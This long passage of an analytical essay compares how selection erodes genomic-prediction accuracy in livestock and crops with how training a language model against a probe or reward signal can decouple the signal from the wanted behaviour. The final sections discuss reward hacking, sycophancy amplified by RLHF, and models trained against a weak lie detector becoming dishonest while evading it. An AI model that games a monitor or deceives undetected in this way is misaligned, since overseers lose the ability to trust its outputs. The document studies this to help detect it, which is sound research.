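A marker can remain just as strongly associated with its causal locus throughout all this. Accuracy falls because the differences between candidates have become smaller while the prediction errors have not. For a standard prediction of breeding values,

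r² = 1 − (variance of prediction errors) / (variance of breeding values)

If the error variance is 0.51 and the variance of breeding values is 1, the accuracy is 0.70. If the variance of breeding values drops to 0.80 and the error variance stays the same, the accuracy falls to 0.60.

### Selecting on the score itself

A breeder who selects on a score removes much of the variation in that score. The selected animals all have high scores, so most of the remaining differences in their breeding values come from factors the score doesn't measure.

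Take the score with an accuracy of 0.70 again, and set the variance of breeding values to 1. The score explains 0.49 of that variance and leaves 0.51 unexplained. Selection reduces the variance of the score by a share k. If scores follow a normal distribution, k = i(i − x), where i is the selection intensity and x is the cut-off in standard deviations above the average. For the top 10%, i is 1.755 and x is 1.28, so k is about 0.83. Among the animals kept, the score explains only 0.08, while the unexplained part is still 0.51. The explained share is now about 14%, and its square root gives an accuracy of 0.37. In general, where r* is the accuracy among the selected animals,

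r*² = r²(1 − k) / (1 − k·r²)

This follows from the general formulas for variances and covariances after selection in *Effects of preselection of genotyped animals on reliability and bias*.

Suppose a second score, which the breeder did not use, also had an accuracy of 0.70 before selection, and its errors are independent of those in the first score. The same formulas give it an accuracy of 0.60 among the selected animals. Selection on a score therefore lowers that score's accuracy much more than the accuracy of a score with independent errors.

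The markers still track the trait, even for the score that the breeder used. Selection reduces the variance of the score and its covariance with breeding value by the same factor, 1 − k, so the slope of breeding value on score does not change. Two selected animals whose scores differ by 100 kg have the same expected difference in breeding value as two unselected animals with the same score gap. Large score differences are less common among the selected animals.

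Much of the lost accuracy returns in the next generation. Each offspring receives a random half of each parent's genes, and this reshuffling, called Mendelian sampling, supplies half of the genetic variance in an unselected population. The other half comes from differences between families, which selection has reduced. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, use this to calculate how accuracy changes when a breeder selects both sexes equally. In the present example, the score explains 0.29 of a total variance of 0.80 among the offspring, which is an accuracy of 0.60. After a few more generations of the same selection, accuracy settles at

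r_eq² = r₀² / [1 + k(1 − r₀²)]

where r₀ is the accuracy before any selection. For an r₀ of 0.70 and a k of 0.83, this gives 0.59. So accuracy drops from 0.70 to 0.37 among the first selected parents, recovers to 0.60 in their offspring and then stays close to that level among each new set of candidates. The formula assumes that the trait depends on so many loci that their frequencies barely change, and it leaves out any decay of LD between markers and causal loci. Those losses would come on top.

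Selecting on a marker score reduces accuracy more than selecting on the trait itself. Van Grevenhof and colleagues compare the two for a trait with a heritability of 0.25, where both have an accuracy of 0.5 before selection. When the breeder keeps the top 5%, accuracy settles at 0.39 for the marker score and 0.47 for the measured trait. The gain per generation falls by 27% with marker selection and by 14% with trait selection. Marker selection concentrates on the part of the genetic variance that the score captures, and so reduces that part most. A measurement of the trait is very noisy but reflects all of the genetic variance, so selecting on it spreads the reduction more widely.

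New variation among offspring helps only if the predictions capture it. A pedigree gives full siblings the same prediction because it doesn't show which genes each one inherited. Bijma calculates in *Accuracies of EBVs* that, without selection, the average of the parents' predictions is 71% as accurate for their offspring as those predictions were for the parents. This falls to 29% if the breeder keeps the top 10%.

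The simulated cattle show the same contrast. In the first generation without trait records, selection reduced the reliability of pedigree predictions from 29% to 3%, but that of marker predictions only from 70% to 63%. The marker predictions also had an advantage because the simulated breeder had selected on pedigrees and trait records, not on the marker score.

### Telling the causes apart

A lower correlation after selection therefore does not by itself show decoupling. The same ambiguity would arise if a probe's scores correlated less well with a model's behaviour after training had pushed most of those scores in one direction.

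Breeders have often overlooked the distinction because their software reports a different kind of accuracy. *Predicting the accuracy of genomic predictions* explains that the usual calculation gives the accuracy a prediction would have in the unselected base population, which can differ from the correlation among candidates in a selected population. In an example by Bijma, a breeder keeps the top 1% of cattle of each sex. The reported accuracy for a cow is 0.43 when predicted from pedigree and 0.78 once she is genotyped, but the correlations that determine the gain are 0.12 and 0.68. The reported figures make genotyping cows look much less valuable than it is because they do not account for how much selection has reduced the value of old information.

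Gorjanc and colleagues tested whether lost variance could explain the whole gap between reported and actual reliability. By the twentieth generation of their simulation, the genetic variance had fallen from 0.28 to 0.16. Half of the loss came from the Bulmer effect and most of the rest from inbreeding. For males with their own trait records, the calculated reliability was 79% with the original variance and 65% with the current one, compared with an actual reliability of 67%. Reliability had fallen because there was less variance left to explain, not because the predictions had become less precise.

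When a breeder has data only on selected animals, a rearranged version of the earlier formula estimates what the accuracy would be among all candidates:

r² = r*² / (1 − k + k·r*²)

An accuracy of 0.37 among the top 10% corresponds to about 0.70 among all candidates, so if the score started at 0.70, selection on it explains the entire fall. An accuracy of 0.20 corresponds to only 0.44, so something else must also have lowered the accuracy, though it could still be a loss of variance from earlier selection. These conversions assume that scores are roughly normal and that the breeder selected on the score alone.

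Three measurements separate the causes of lost accuracy better than the correlation does: the linkage disequilibrium (LD) between markers and causal loci, the remaining variance, and the accuracy in an unselected sample. The best unselected sample is a control line drawn from the same base population and mated at random for the same number of generations.

| Cause | LD between marker and causal locus | Variance in breeding values | Accuracy in an unselected control line |
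|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination | Falls | About the same | Also falls |
| Distance from the reference population | About the same | About the same | Also falls |
| Fixation of the marker only | Zero at that marker | Remains at the causal locus | Not affected |
| Fixation of marker and causal locus | Zero | Permanently lower | Not affected |
| Bulmer effect | About the same | Lower, but recovers if selection stops | Not affected |
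| Selection on the score | About the same | Lower, mainly in the part the score predicts | Not affected |

These patterns each assume a single cause, but in a real programme several operate at once. A control line also shows only the changes that occur over time without selection, so it would not reveal the faster decoupling that happens when selection fixes nearby markers. If the line is small, some of its markers will also become fixed by chance.

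The LD column is the hardest to fill in because breeders rarely know where the causal loci are. They can re-estimate the marker effects in a later generation and compare them with the earlier ones, but the estimates are noisy. Dutta and colleagues split one simulated population into animals with odd and even identification numbers, two groups that should not differ systematically. The marker effects estimated from the two halves agreed less well than the breeding values predicted from those effects. A changed marker effect is therefore weak evidence that LD has changed.

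Variance is easier to interpret, at least in simulations. Melchinger and Frisch divide the actual genetic variance by the variance that the same variants would produce if all loci were independent. Fixation lowers both quantities, so a ratio below 1 indicates the Bulmer effect. In their maize simulation with a heritability of 0.8 and the larger reference population, the ratio fell from about 1.0 to below 0.9. In a real population, a breeder can stop selecting in part of the herd for a few generations and see how much variance returns.

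Another useful check is the slope of breeding value on score. *Semi-parametric estimates of population accuracy and bias of predictions of breeding values* calls this dispersion and treats it separately from accuracy. Weaker LD lowers the slope because a given difference in score corresponds to a smaller difference in breeding value. Selecting on the score alone does not change the slope. But if the breeder used a different score to choose the animals, the slope can fall without any decoupling. With two independent scores that each have an accuracy of 0.70, selecting the top 10% on one lowers the slope for the other from 1 to 0.74. To interpret a reduced slope, the breeder needs to know what information was used to select the animals.

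## How fast did accuracy fall in simulations, herds and crops?

Accuracy declines even without selection, so researchers have to compare the same population with and without selection to measure how much it adds to the decline. This is easy in a simulation, but commercial breeders rarely do it because leaving animals unselected means giving up genetic gain.

### Selection compared with random mating

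*Determining the stability of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values* (Hollifield, Lourenco and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.72 over five generations without new trait records, or about 3% a generation, in a 2001 simulation by Meuwissen and colleagues where animals mated without selection. In *Long-term response to genomic selection*, where the simulated breeders did select, accuracy fell by an average of at least 13% a generation. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the two simulations also differed in other ways. For example, Meuwissen and colleagues gave their trait only a few major genes, which probably made the predictions last longer.

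Muir (2007) compared selection on the predictions with random mating of the animals in one simulation. Jannink reports that accuracy fell much faster under selection. *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* reports that Muir also found that marker predictions could become less accurate than pedigree predictions under selection, as the favourable linkage disequilibrium (LD) eroded. Muir's populations were small and the selection was strong, so the effect may well be weaker in a large commercial population.

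The random-mating arm is the control because it matches the selected arm in everything except selection. In both arms, chromosomes recombine at the same rate, the marker effects are equally old, and the animals are the same number of generations from the reference population. Suppose accuracy starts at 0.70 and after five generations is 0.60 with random mating and 0.35 with selection. Then 0.10 of the loss would have happened anyway, and selection caused the other 0.25. Without the control, a breeder might blame selection for the entire loss of 0.35.

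A fair control also needs the same number of parents, since a population with few parents loses variants by chance. Viana, da Silva and Lopes (2025), in *Efficiency of Recurrent Genomic Selection in Panmictic Populations*, simulated seven cycles of selection for feed efficiency in broiler chickens. They selected 400 females and 80 males as parents in each cycle, and drew the same numbers at random in the control. In one of their populations, genetic variance fell by 84% to 97% under selection and by 65% in the control. They had made this population by crossing two others, one with far more favourable variants, so favourable variants tended to occur together. This had inflated the variance, and recombination then removed the excess.

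The selected arm became more inbred than the control, even though both had the same number of parents, because selection often picks several parents from the same good family. The average inbreeding coefficient (the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene descend from the same ancestral copy) reached about 0.02 in the control and as much as 0.10 under selection. Selection caused the extra inbreeding, so it should count as part of the difference between the arms.

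However, the comparison measures only the total accuracy lost under selection. It does not separate the loss caused by a weaker link between markers and trait (decoupling) from the loss caused by lost variance.

Real populations seldom have an unselected control group. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes one at the University of Minnesota, which has kept an unselected line of Holsteins since 1964 alongside a line selected for milk, under the same management. Milk yield stayed the same in the unselected line, while in the selected line it followed the national average, which rose by 79% in 40 years, to 11,324 kg a year. This is good evidence that selection raised yield, but it does not test marker accuracy, because almost all of the selection happened before breeders had genomic predictions.

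### Twenty seasons of simulated barley

Most early studies of genomic selection covered only one or two cycles, so Jannink simulated what happens later. He started from the DNA of 192 inbred lines in the University of Minnesota's spring barley programme, so that the simulation would begin with the LD of a real breeding population. The lines had 983 usable markers. In each run he picked 100 of them at random to serve as causal loci and hid these from the prediction model, leaving 883 for prediction.

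Each cycle began with 200 candidates, and the best 20 became the parents of the next 200. The initial reference population had either 200 or 1,000 lines. The extra 800 lines in the larger population supplied data but could not become parents, so any advantage came from better predictions, not from a wider choice of parents. Jannink simulated 20 seasons and repeated each combination of settings 100 times, with a new base population and new causal loci each time.

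A cycle of selection on the measured trait took two seasons, one to produce the new lines and one to grow and measure them, while a cycle of selection on markers took one season. Twenty seasons allowed ten cycles of trait selection or 19 of marker selection. The simulated breeder who selected on markers also kept measuring the trait. In the version Jannink discusses most, the breeder added the candidates from every second season to the reference population once they had trait records, then re-estimated the marker effects.

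Marker selection made faster progress at first than selection on the measured trait, whatever the heritability or the size of the reference population. After about 12 cycles, it produced very little further gain. By the end of the 20 seasons, selection on the measured trait was producing more gain per season.

Accuracy was higher in the seasons when new trait records had just come in and lower in the seasons between, but the general trend was downward. The breeder had new data every other season, so the decline was not simply the result of estimating marker effects once and never measuring again.

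Jannink gives the loss of genetic variance as the most immediate cause of the plateau, and attributes most of that loss to inbreeding. Marker selection generally caused more inbreeding per cycle than trait selection, and it went through twice as many cycles. The markers' weakening link to the trait also contributed, since LD between the causal loci and their best markers had begun to decay about five seasons before the plateau.

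Low accuracy and inbreeding also seem to have reinforced each other. A genomic prediction reflects both how good a candidate's family is and how the candidate differs from its siblings. Jannink suggests that as accuracy falls, the family part makes up more of the prediction. Siblings then get similar scores, so the breeder tends to select them together. This increases inbreeding, which removes variance and lowers accuracy further. His results fit this account, since inbreeding rose whenever accuracy dropped, both from season to season and over the whole run. Earlier theory had predicted that the rate of inbreeding would not depend on accuracy.

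Some of the harm came before LD had decayed, when the population lost many favourable variants in the first generation. Selection on the score does nothing to keep a rare variant that no marker tracks well, and the variant can easily disappear when only 20 of 200 candidates become parents. Selection on the measured trait also lost many variants in the first generation, but marker selection lost them faster over the following seasons. Re-estimating the marker effects cannot bring these variants back. The breeder would have to cross in new material or wait for a mutation.

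Jannink's remedy was to give more weight to a marker when its favourable variant was rare. This raised the final gain by 14% to 28%, averaging 22% across settings, and reduced the early gain very little. It worked partly because a rare variant adds more variance as it becomes more common. Inbreeding per cycle fell to about the level seen under trait selection, and after the first few seasons the population lost favourable variants more slowly than under trait selection. LD also lasted longer.

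The weighted score was less accurate than the ordinary score for about the first half of the 20 seasons and more accurate in the second half. A breeder who chose between the two methods by their accuracy in the first cycle would have picked the one that did worse in the long run.

The size of this benefit depends on the genetic model. Jannink's causal loci all contributed equally to the variance, so the rare variants had large effects, which suits a method that gives them more weight. When he drew the effects at random instead, weighting still raised the final gain by 10% to 15%.

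Other features of Jannink's simulation probably made marker selection in general look better than it is. He drew the causal loci from the marker set, so they were probably in stronger LD with the remaining markers than real causal loci would be. He also left out new mutations. Trait selection can use a mutation as soon as it affects the trait, but a reference population that predates the mutation contains no information about it. On the other hand, he assumed that markers only halve the length of a cycle, and in practice they often shorten it more. He regards the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a forecast for any particular crop.

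### Laying hens and pigs

Nobody knows the true breeding value of a real animal, so researchers estimate accuracy indirectly. A common method is to correlate the predictions with the measured trait and divide the result by √h², the correlation a perfect prediction would have.

*Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* used this method on a commercial line of brown-egg layers. The reference population had 777 birds from two generations, with 23,356 markers each. Only 295 of them had their own trait records, and the rest contributed through their relatives' records. The researchers then predicted 16 traits, such as egg weight, shell colour and age at sexual maturity, in five later generations of about 300 birds each.

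Marker predictions had an accuracy of 0.43 in the first generation after the reference data and 0.33 in the second. Accuracy based on family relationships alone would have fallen to 0.30, so most of this first drop probably came from losing relationship information. The accuracy of pedigree predictions fell at about that rate, and for some traits they were practically useless when more than three generations separated the birds from the reference population. The accuracy of marker predictions fell more slowly after the first drop. When the researchers added another generation of data and re-estimated the marker effects, accuracy in the second generation was 0.49 instead of 0.33.

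The accuracy that remained after five generations depended heavily on the trait. For the four traits that seemed to involve the fewest causal loci, it was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the statistical method. For the four that seemed to involve the most, it was about 0.23 with every method. The researchers attribute this remaining accuracy to LD.

Selection on these hens differed from the selection Muir simulated. The company selected parents on pedigree predictions up to the third generation, and after that on a combination of marker predictions and measured traits. It also selected for 16 traits at once, which limits the pressure on any one of them. The hens therefore show how marker predictions lose accuracy over generations when breeders select mostly on other information. With about 300 birds per generation, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.06, and dividing by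 √h² makes it larger. The averages over several traits are therefore much more reliable than the figures for single traits.

Hollifield and colleagues had far more data, from 53,147 genotyped commercial pigs at Smithfield Premium Genetics. The data covered 11 generations, of which they used nine. They studied growth (heritability 0.21, about 161,000 records) and a fitness trait related to prolificacy (heritability 0.06, about 28,000 records). They estimated accuracy by comparing predictions made with and without the records of later generations.

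Viana and colleagues summarise Hollifield and colleagues' result as a decline in accuracy of 19% for growth and 41% for fitness over nine generations. The percentages are right, but the time span is misleading. Average accuracy fell by 0.13 from 0.69 for growth and by 0.19 from 0.46 for fitness, measured from the first generation after the reference data to the ninth generation of the dataset. Hollifield and colleagues used four reference populations, the earliest ending at generation 4 and the latest at generation 7, so the averages cover declines over one to four generations.

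With a reference population that ended at generation 4, accuracy fell between generations 5 and 9 from 0.55 to 0.42 for growth and from 0.46 to 0.22 for fitness.

| Population | Source | First accuracy | Later accuracy | Generations between | Average fall per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated animals, no selection | Meuwissen and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.72 | 5 | 3% |
| Pigs, growth | Hollifield and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.42 | 4 | 7% |
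| Pigs, fitness | Hollifield and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.22 | 4 | 17% |
| Laying hens, 16 traits | *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations* | 0.43 | 0.33 | 1 | 23% |

The figure for hens covers only the first generation, when relationship information fades fastest, so it overstates how quickly accuracy fell in the long run.

In these pigs, accuracy fell faster for the fitness trait than for growth, although the company selected directly and strongly for growth in every generation and affected the fitness trait only indirectly. From Muir's result alone, one might expect the opposite. But growth had a higher heritability and about six times as many records, which apparently outweighed the effect of selection. This doesn't contradict Muir, because neither trait had an unselected control. It does suggest that the amount of data behind a prediction can matter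 more than how hard the breeder selects on it.

Commercial pigs descend from fairly few ancestors, so their genome behaves roughly like 5,000 independently inherited segments. Hollifield and colleagues argue that if the reference population is large enough to estimate each segment's effect well, predictions should stay accurate for many generations, even under selection. By their rough calculation, the growth records contained as much information as 5,000 sires whose breeding values were known with an accuracy of 0.80. For fitness, the equivalent accuracy was only 0.25.

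This argument assumes that the effects of genes add up. If genes interact, the effect of one variant depends on which others are common in the population, and selection changes which ones are common. An estimated marker effect can then become wrong even if the marker stays in perfect LD with its causal locus. Hollifield and colleagues mention such interactions as a reason why accuracy might not last in the long run under very strong selection.

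They also report the slope of the later predictions on the earlier ones. Between generations 5 and 9, it fell from 0.84 to 0.66 for growth and from 0.63 to 0.21 for fitness. By generation 9, a difference of 100 units in predicted fitness corresponded to a difference of only 21 units in the later predictions, which used all the records. Selection on the score alone would not lower this slope, so these falls are better evidence of decoupling than the falls in accuracy. They are not conclusive, because the company was also selecting on other information. The slopes were also well below 1 from the start, particularly for fitness, so part of the problem was poor estimation rather than decay.

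*A study of Genomic Prediction across Generations of Two Korean Pig Populations* covers five traits for growth, fat and meat content in smaller herds of 3,149 Landrace and 5,053 Yorkshire pigs. When the researchers used only the oldest generation (431 Landrace and 1,475 Yorkshire pigs) as the reference population, accuracy declined in later generations for every trait in both breeds. The genomic relationship between the reference population and the later pigs also declined. Accuracy rose when they used the previous generation or all previous generations instead.

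These results agree in direction, but the size of the decline is hard to interpret. The study reports the correlation with the measured trait without dividing by √h², so a change in heritability looks like a change in accuracy. For average back fat in Landrace pigs, the estimated heritability was 0.83 in the oldest generation and 0.31 in the youngest. If both estimates were right, the correlation would have fallen by 39% even with no change in the accuracy of the predictions. The study also does not report how strongly the breeders selected, and leaves that question for later work.

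### Dairy cattle since 2009

Genomic selection has still worked in practice. The United States released its first official genomic evaluations for Holsteins and Jerseys in January 2009. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* reports that within a few years, most matings were to bulls that had only a genomic evaluation. By 2021, 71% of artificial inseminations in US dairy herds used bulls with no daughters in milk, according to *The Effect of Genomics*, published by the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding.

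Genetic gain accelerated under genomic selection. *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* (Cole, 2025), a conference paper, reports that the rate of gain in US Holstein bulls has almost doubled for protein yield and risen by about 50% for fat yield. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls in France born before and after genomic selection began. Annual gain rose by 50% in the Montbéliarde breed, 71% in the Normande and 33% in the Holstein.

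Breeders usually express such gains as the average predicted breeding value of the animals born each year. If the predictions came only from markers, this average would be weak evidence, because it would test the marker-based score against itself. Guinan (2021), in *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*, avoided most of this problem for bulls by including only those with at least ten daughters, whose milk records contribute to the predictions. Among Jersey bulls, the average breeding value for milk rose by 909 kg between 2009 and 2017. Cole also cites a 2024 validation study of genotyped heifers that found the gains from genomics were sometimes larger than predicted.

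Much of the improvement came from faster breeding, because breeders no longer wait for a bull's daughters to produce milk before they use him widely. The generation interval is the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Guinan cites an analysis in which this interval for US Holstein bulls fell from seven years for sires and four for dams to about two and a half for both. Cole reports that generation intervals are now close to their biological minimum.

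A shorter generation interval can more than make up for lower accuracy. Suppose breeding values are estimated with an accuracy of 0.90 for bulls with milking daughters and 0.65 for young bulls chosen on markers, and the generation intervals are six and three years. With the same selection intensity, the young bulls give 44% more gain per year, even though the gain per generation is 28% lower.

Something like this seems to have happened in France. Generation intervals shrank by a factor of 1.7 in Montbéliarde, 1.9 in Normande and 2 in Holstein. Dividing the increase in annual gain by these factors gives a gain per generation about 12% lower than before in Montbéliarde, 10% lower in Normande and 33% lower in Holstein. The calculation is rough, and lower accuracy is only one possible reason for the drop. But it shows that genomic selection can succeed in practice even while each round of selection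 achieves less than before.

Dairy predictions also seem to last relatively well. Hollifield and colleagues cite a finding that, for Holstein production traits, reliability two generations after the reference population was 90% of its value after one generation. Accuracy, which is the square root of reliability, therefore kept about 95% of its value, compared with 77% in the laying hens. The Holstein reference population is very large, which fits the argument that more data makes predictions more durable.

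Inbreeding has increased in Holsteins, as it did in Jannink's barley. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* estimates that the average inbreeding coefficient of North American Holsteins rose from 0.12 in 2011 to 0.15 in 2016. Guinan reports inbreeding of 12.6% in Holstein bulls and 8.8% in Holstein cows for 2017, calls the trend alarming, and proposes penalising highly inbred bulls in the selection index. Guinan also notes that in the French study, the loss of genetic diversity sped up in Holsteins but not in the other two breeds.

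So far the effect on genetic variance is probably small. If variance shrinks in proportion to 1 − F, where F is the inbreeding coefficient, a rise from 0.12 to 0.15 removes only about 3% of it. Dairy cattle have also had little time to reach a plateau like the one in the barley simulation, which came after about 12 cycles. At two and a half to three years per generation, only about six generations passed between 2009 and 2025. Continued gains in dairy cattle are therefore not good evidence that Jannink was wrong about the long term.

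Dairy breeders also kept measuring milk. Cole recalls that when genomic selection was new, many people asked whether the industry could cut the cost of collecting trait records, and he concludes that continued data collection has proved essential. CDCB counts 4.1 million US cows on official milk recording in 2021. The US database now holds more than ten million genotypes, over 90% of them from females. Many of those females later get milk records, as do the daughters of each young bull, a few years after breeders choose him on his markers. Later evaluations include these records, so breeders do not keep using marker effects that no longer hold for long.

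Dairy breeders never stopped measuring their cattle, so their records cannot show how long the 2009 marker effects would have kept working without updates. The simulation by Viana and colleagues gives some idea of how much gain breeders lose by not updating. In a population with strong LD, a breeder who never updated the marker effects made 9% less total gain over seven cycles than one who did. In a population with weak LD, the gain was 55% less.

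## Does the theory of selection carry over to training a model?

Results from breeding apply to model training only as far as the two processes follow the same rules, which they do in part. The same formula describes how selection makes some genetic variants more common among animals and how reinforcement learning makes some answers more common among a model's outputs. But training can also change the activations that a probe reads, and breeding has no close equivalent.

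### A shared formula

Developers usually train a language model to earn reward but penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, and let the reward be an interpretability signal, such as a probe score. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, divided by a constant β. A larger β means a weaker penalty and therefore more pressure on the signal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, and Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, both start from the best possible policy under this objective:

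π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · signal(y)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that depends only on its signal. Real training algorithms only approximate this optimum.

Now suppose the developer cares about a behaviour such as honesty. If β increases slightly, each answer's probability changes in proportion to how far its signal lies above the current average. Adding up these changes over all answers gives

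dE_β[behaviour]/dβ = Cov_β(signal, behaviour)

E_β is the average over the answers of the policy π_β, and Cov_β is the covariance over those answers, which equals the correlation between signal and behaviour times the product of their standard deviations. More pressure on the signal therefore improves the behaviour when this covariance is positive, has no effect on it when the covariance is zero, and makes it worse when the covariance is negative. The average signal rises in every case, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative, so a rising probe score is no evidence that the behaviour is improving.

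Geneticists found the same relationship decades earlier. Robertson (1966), in *A mathematical model of the culling process in dairy cattle*, wanted to know how much milk yield improves when farmers cull cows for reasons that nobody fully knows. He showed that the covariance between the relative survival of groups of offspring and their average yield gives a direct estimate of the genetic gain, whatever the farmers' reasons. Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, give the general version, the Robertson–Price identity:

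change in average trait = Cov(w, trait)

Here w is relative fitness, an individual's survival or number of offspring divided by the population average. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact result of the same form for training. The change in average behaviour from π₀ to π_β equals the covariance, across the starting model's answers, between the behaviour and exp(β · signal)/Z, which takes the place of relative fitness. The breeder's formula R = i · r · σ_A is this same covariance when the breeder picks parents by a score.

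The next generation changes only if the covariance involves something that parents pass on. Hajduk and colleagues studied 26 years of records on superb fairy-wrens, an Australian songbird, and found that heavier nestlings were more likely to survive to independence. But they found no sign that the genes for a heavier body also improved survival. At least part of the correlation arose because nestling mass and survival rose and fell together, both between years and within them. Selecting heavier nestlings because of that shared variation would not make their offspring heavier.

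Training on a probe can fail in the same way, because the formula for π_β applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a model is honest 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% of the time on hard ones, and its probe reading is good at the same rates. Suppose also that honesty and the reading are independent within each kind of prompt. Over an equal mixture of easy and hard prompts, the correlation between reading and honesty is 0.64 and the probe's AUC is 0.82, but favouring answers with good readings on each prompt does not change how often the model is honest. A developer can check for this problem before training by sampling several answers to the same prompt and measuring how well the probe ranks them by honesty.

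Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the covariance predicts the direction of change, using reward models instead of probes. They took prompts in which the user states a false belief, had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N fresh answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N increased, agreement with the false belief became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less common on the others. Best-of-N is probably the closest thing in AI to what a breeder does, since it selects among existing candidates without changing them.

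### Four types of output

The simplest case has four types of output, each with a good (M) or bad (m) probe reading and either the wanted (Q) or unwanted (q) behaviour. Before training, 40% of outputs are MQ, 10% are Mq, 10% are mQ and 40% are mq. Half the outputs show the wanted behaviour, and the correlation between reading and behaviour is 0.60.

| Training | MQ | Mq | mQ | mq | Total Q | Correlation |
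|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Weight M by 4 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Weight M by 100 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Weight M by 4 and q by 3, three times | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

If training weights every output with a good reading by 4, the share of outputs with the wanted behaviour rises from 50% to 68%. A weight of 100 raises it to 79%. The share cannot exceed 80%, because training on the reading alone gives MQ and Mq the same weight, so they stay in their original ratio of four to one.

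The correlation falls to 0.15 at the higher weight, and the probe's AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.52, barely better than chance. But the probability that an output with a given reading is Q has not changed. It is still 80% for good readings and 20% for bad ones. The correlation has fallen because 99% of outputs now have a good reading, so the reading hardly varies. Breeders see the same thing when a marker approaches fixation while its causal locus still varies. Training has not taught the model to evade the probe, but a developer who measured only the AUC on the trained model's own outputs might conclude that it had.

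How much a behaviour can change also depends on how much it varied at the start. For a yes-or-no behaviour with frequency p, Shapira and colleagues show that the change equals p(1 − p) times the difference in average weight between outputs with and without the behaviour, divided by Z. In the example with a weight of 4, the average weight is 3.4 for Q and 1.6 for q, and Z is 2.5, so the change is 0.25 × 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.18. If the model had shown the wanted behaviour only 1% of the time at the start, p(1 − p) would have been about 0.01 instead of 0.25.

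Selecting on a signal does not necessarily weaken its correlation with the behaviour. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, weighting outputs by exp(β · signal) shifts both averages but leaves the variances and the correlation unchanged, so the behaviour keeps improving at the same rate however large β is. Real outputs stop fitting a normal distribution as selection gets stronger, if only because honesty can't exceed 100%. The effect of strong selection depends on the few outputs with the highest scores, and the original correlation gives almost no information about those.

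Suppose a probe scores a good reading as 1 and a bad one as 0, but one output in a thousand belongs to a fifth type, which shows the unwanted behaviour and scores 3. If training weights a score of 1 by 4, it weights a score of 3 by 4³, or 64, and the wanted behaviour still rises to 66% of outputs. If it weights a score of 1 by 100, it weights the rare type by 100³, or a million. The rare type then makes up 95% of outputs, and the wanted behaviour falls to 4%. A developer who labelled 500 outputs before training would have a 61% chance of seeing no examples of the rare type.

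Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model of this kind, in which an automated judge overrates bad outputs that the starting model seldom produces. The judge's average error on ordinary outputs is tiny, but strong optimisation makes the bad outputs dominate. Breeders have some protection from this because an animal carries zero, one or two copies of a variant at each marker, which limits how extreme its score can be. A probe's raw score on strange text has no comparable limit.

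### When bad behaviour pays

So far, training has rewarded only the probe reading. It usually rewards something else too, such as how much users like an answer, and outputs with the unwanted behaviour may score higher on that. Suppose each round of training weights M by 4 and q by 3. After three rounds, 95% of outputs have a good probe reading, but only 12% show the wanted behaviour.

The covariance formula gives the condition for things to start off in the right direction. Let s be the logarithm of the weight on M and t the logarithm of the weight on q. The quantity that training increases is then s for every output with a good reading plus t for every output with the unwanted behaviour. Its covariance with the wanted behaviour is s·D − t·p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of Q and D is the linkage disequilibrium (LD) between M and Q, p(MQ) − p(M)p(Q). The wanted behaviour therefore improves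 at first only if

s·D > t·p(1 − p)

In the example, D is 0.15 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. With a weight of 4 on M, the left side is 1.39 × 0.15 = 0.21. With a weight of 3 on q, the right side is 1.10 × 0.25 = 0.27. The right side is larger, so the behaviour gets worse from the start.

If the weight on q is 2 instead, the right side is only 0.17 and the condition holds. The wanted behaviour rises to 52% after one round, then falls to 45% after two and 32% after three. Once most outputs have a good reading, D is small and the probe has little left to select on, but the bonus for q is as strong as before. Judging a long run by a short trial can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. Similarly, in Jannink's simulated barley, the method that was more accurate in the first cycle ended up with less gain.

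Putting more weight on the probe helps only up to a point. Even an infinite weight on M leaves four MQ outputs for every Mq output, so if the total bonus for q exceeds a factor of 4, most outputs will be unwanted whatever the weight on the probe. A bonus of 3 per round exceeds that limit by the second round and reaches 27 by the third.

The experiment by Cundy and Gleave fits this reasoning. A lie that their detector missed earned 1 point more than a truthful answer, so training multiplies the ratio of undetected lies to truthful answers by exp(β). Suppose the model begins by lying half the time. If the detector catches 95% of lies, truthful answers initially outnumber undetected lies by 20 to 1, so the lies overtake them only when exp(β) exceeds 20. If the detector catches 57%, exp(β) only has to exceed about 2.3. When exp(β) is between those values, training with the strong detector produces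 a mostly honest model, while training with the weak one produces a mostly dishonest model, as Cundy and Gleave found. The calculation also suggests that the strong detector would have failed under enough pressure, although real training may never reach that point.

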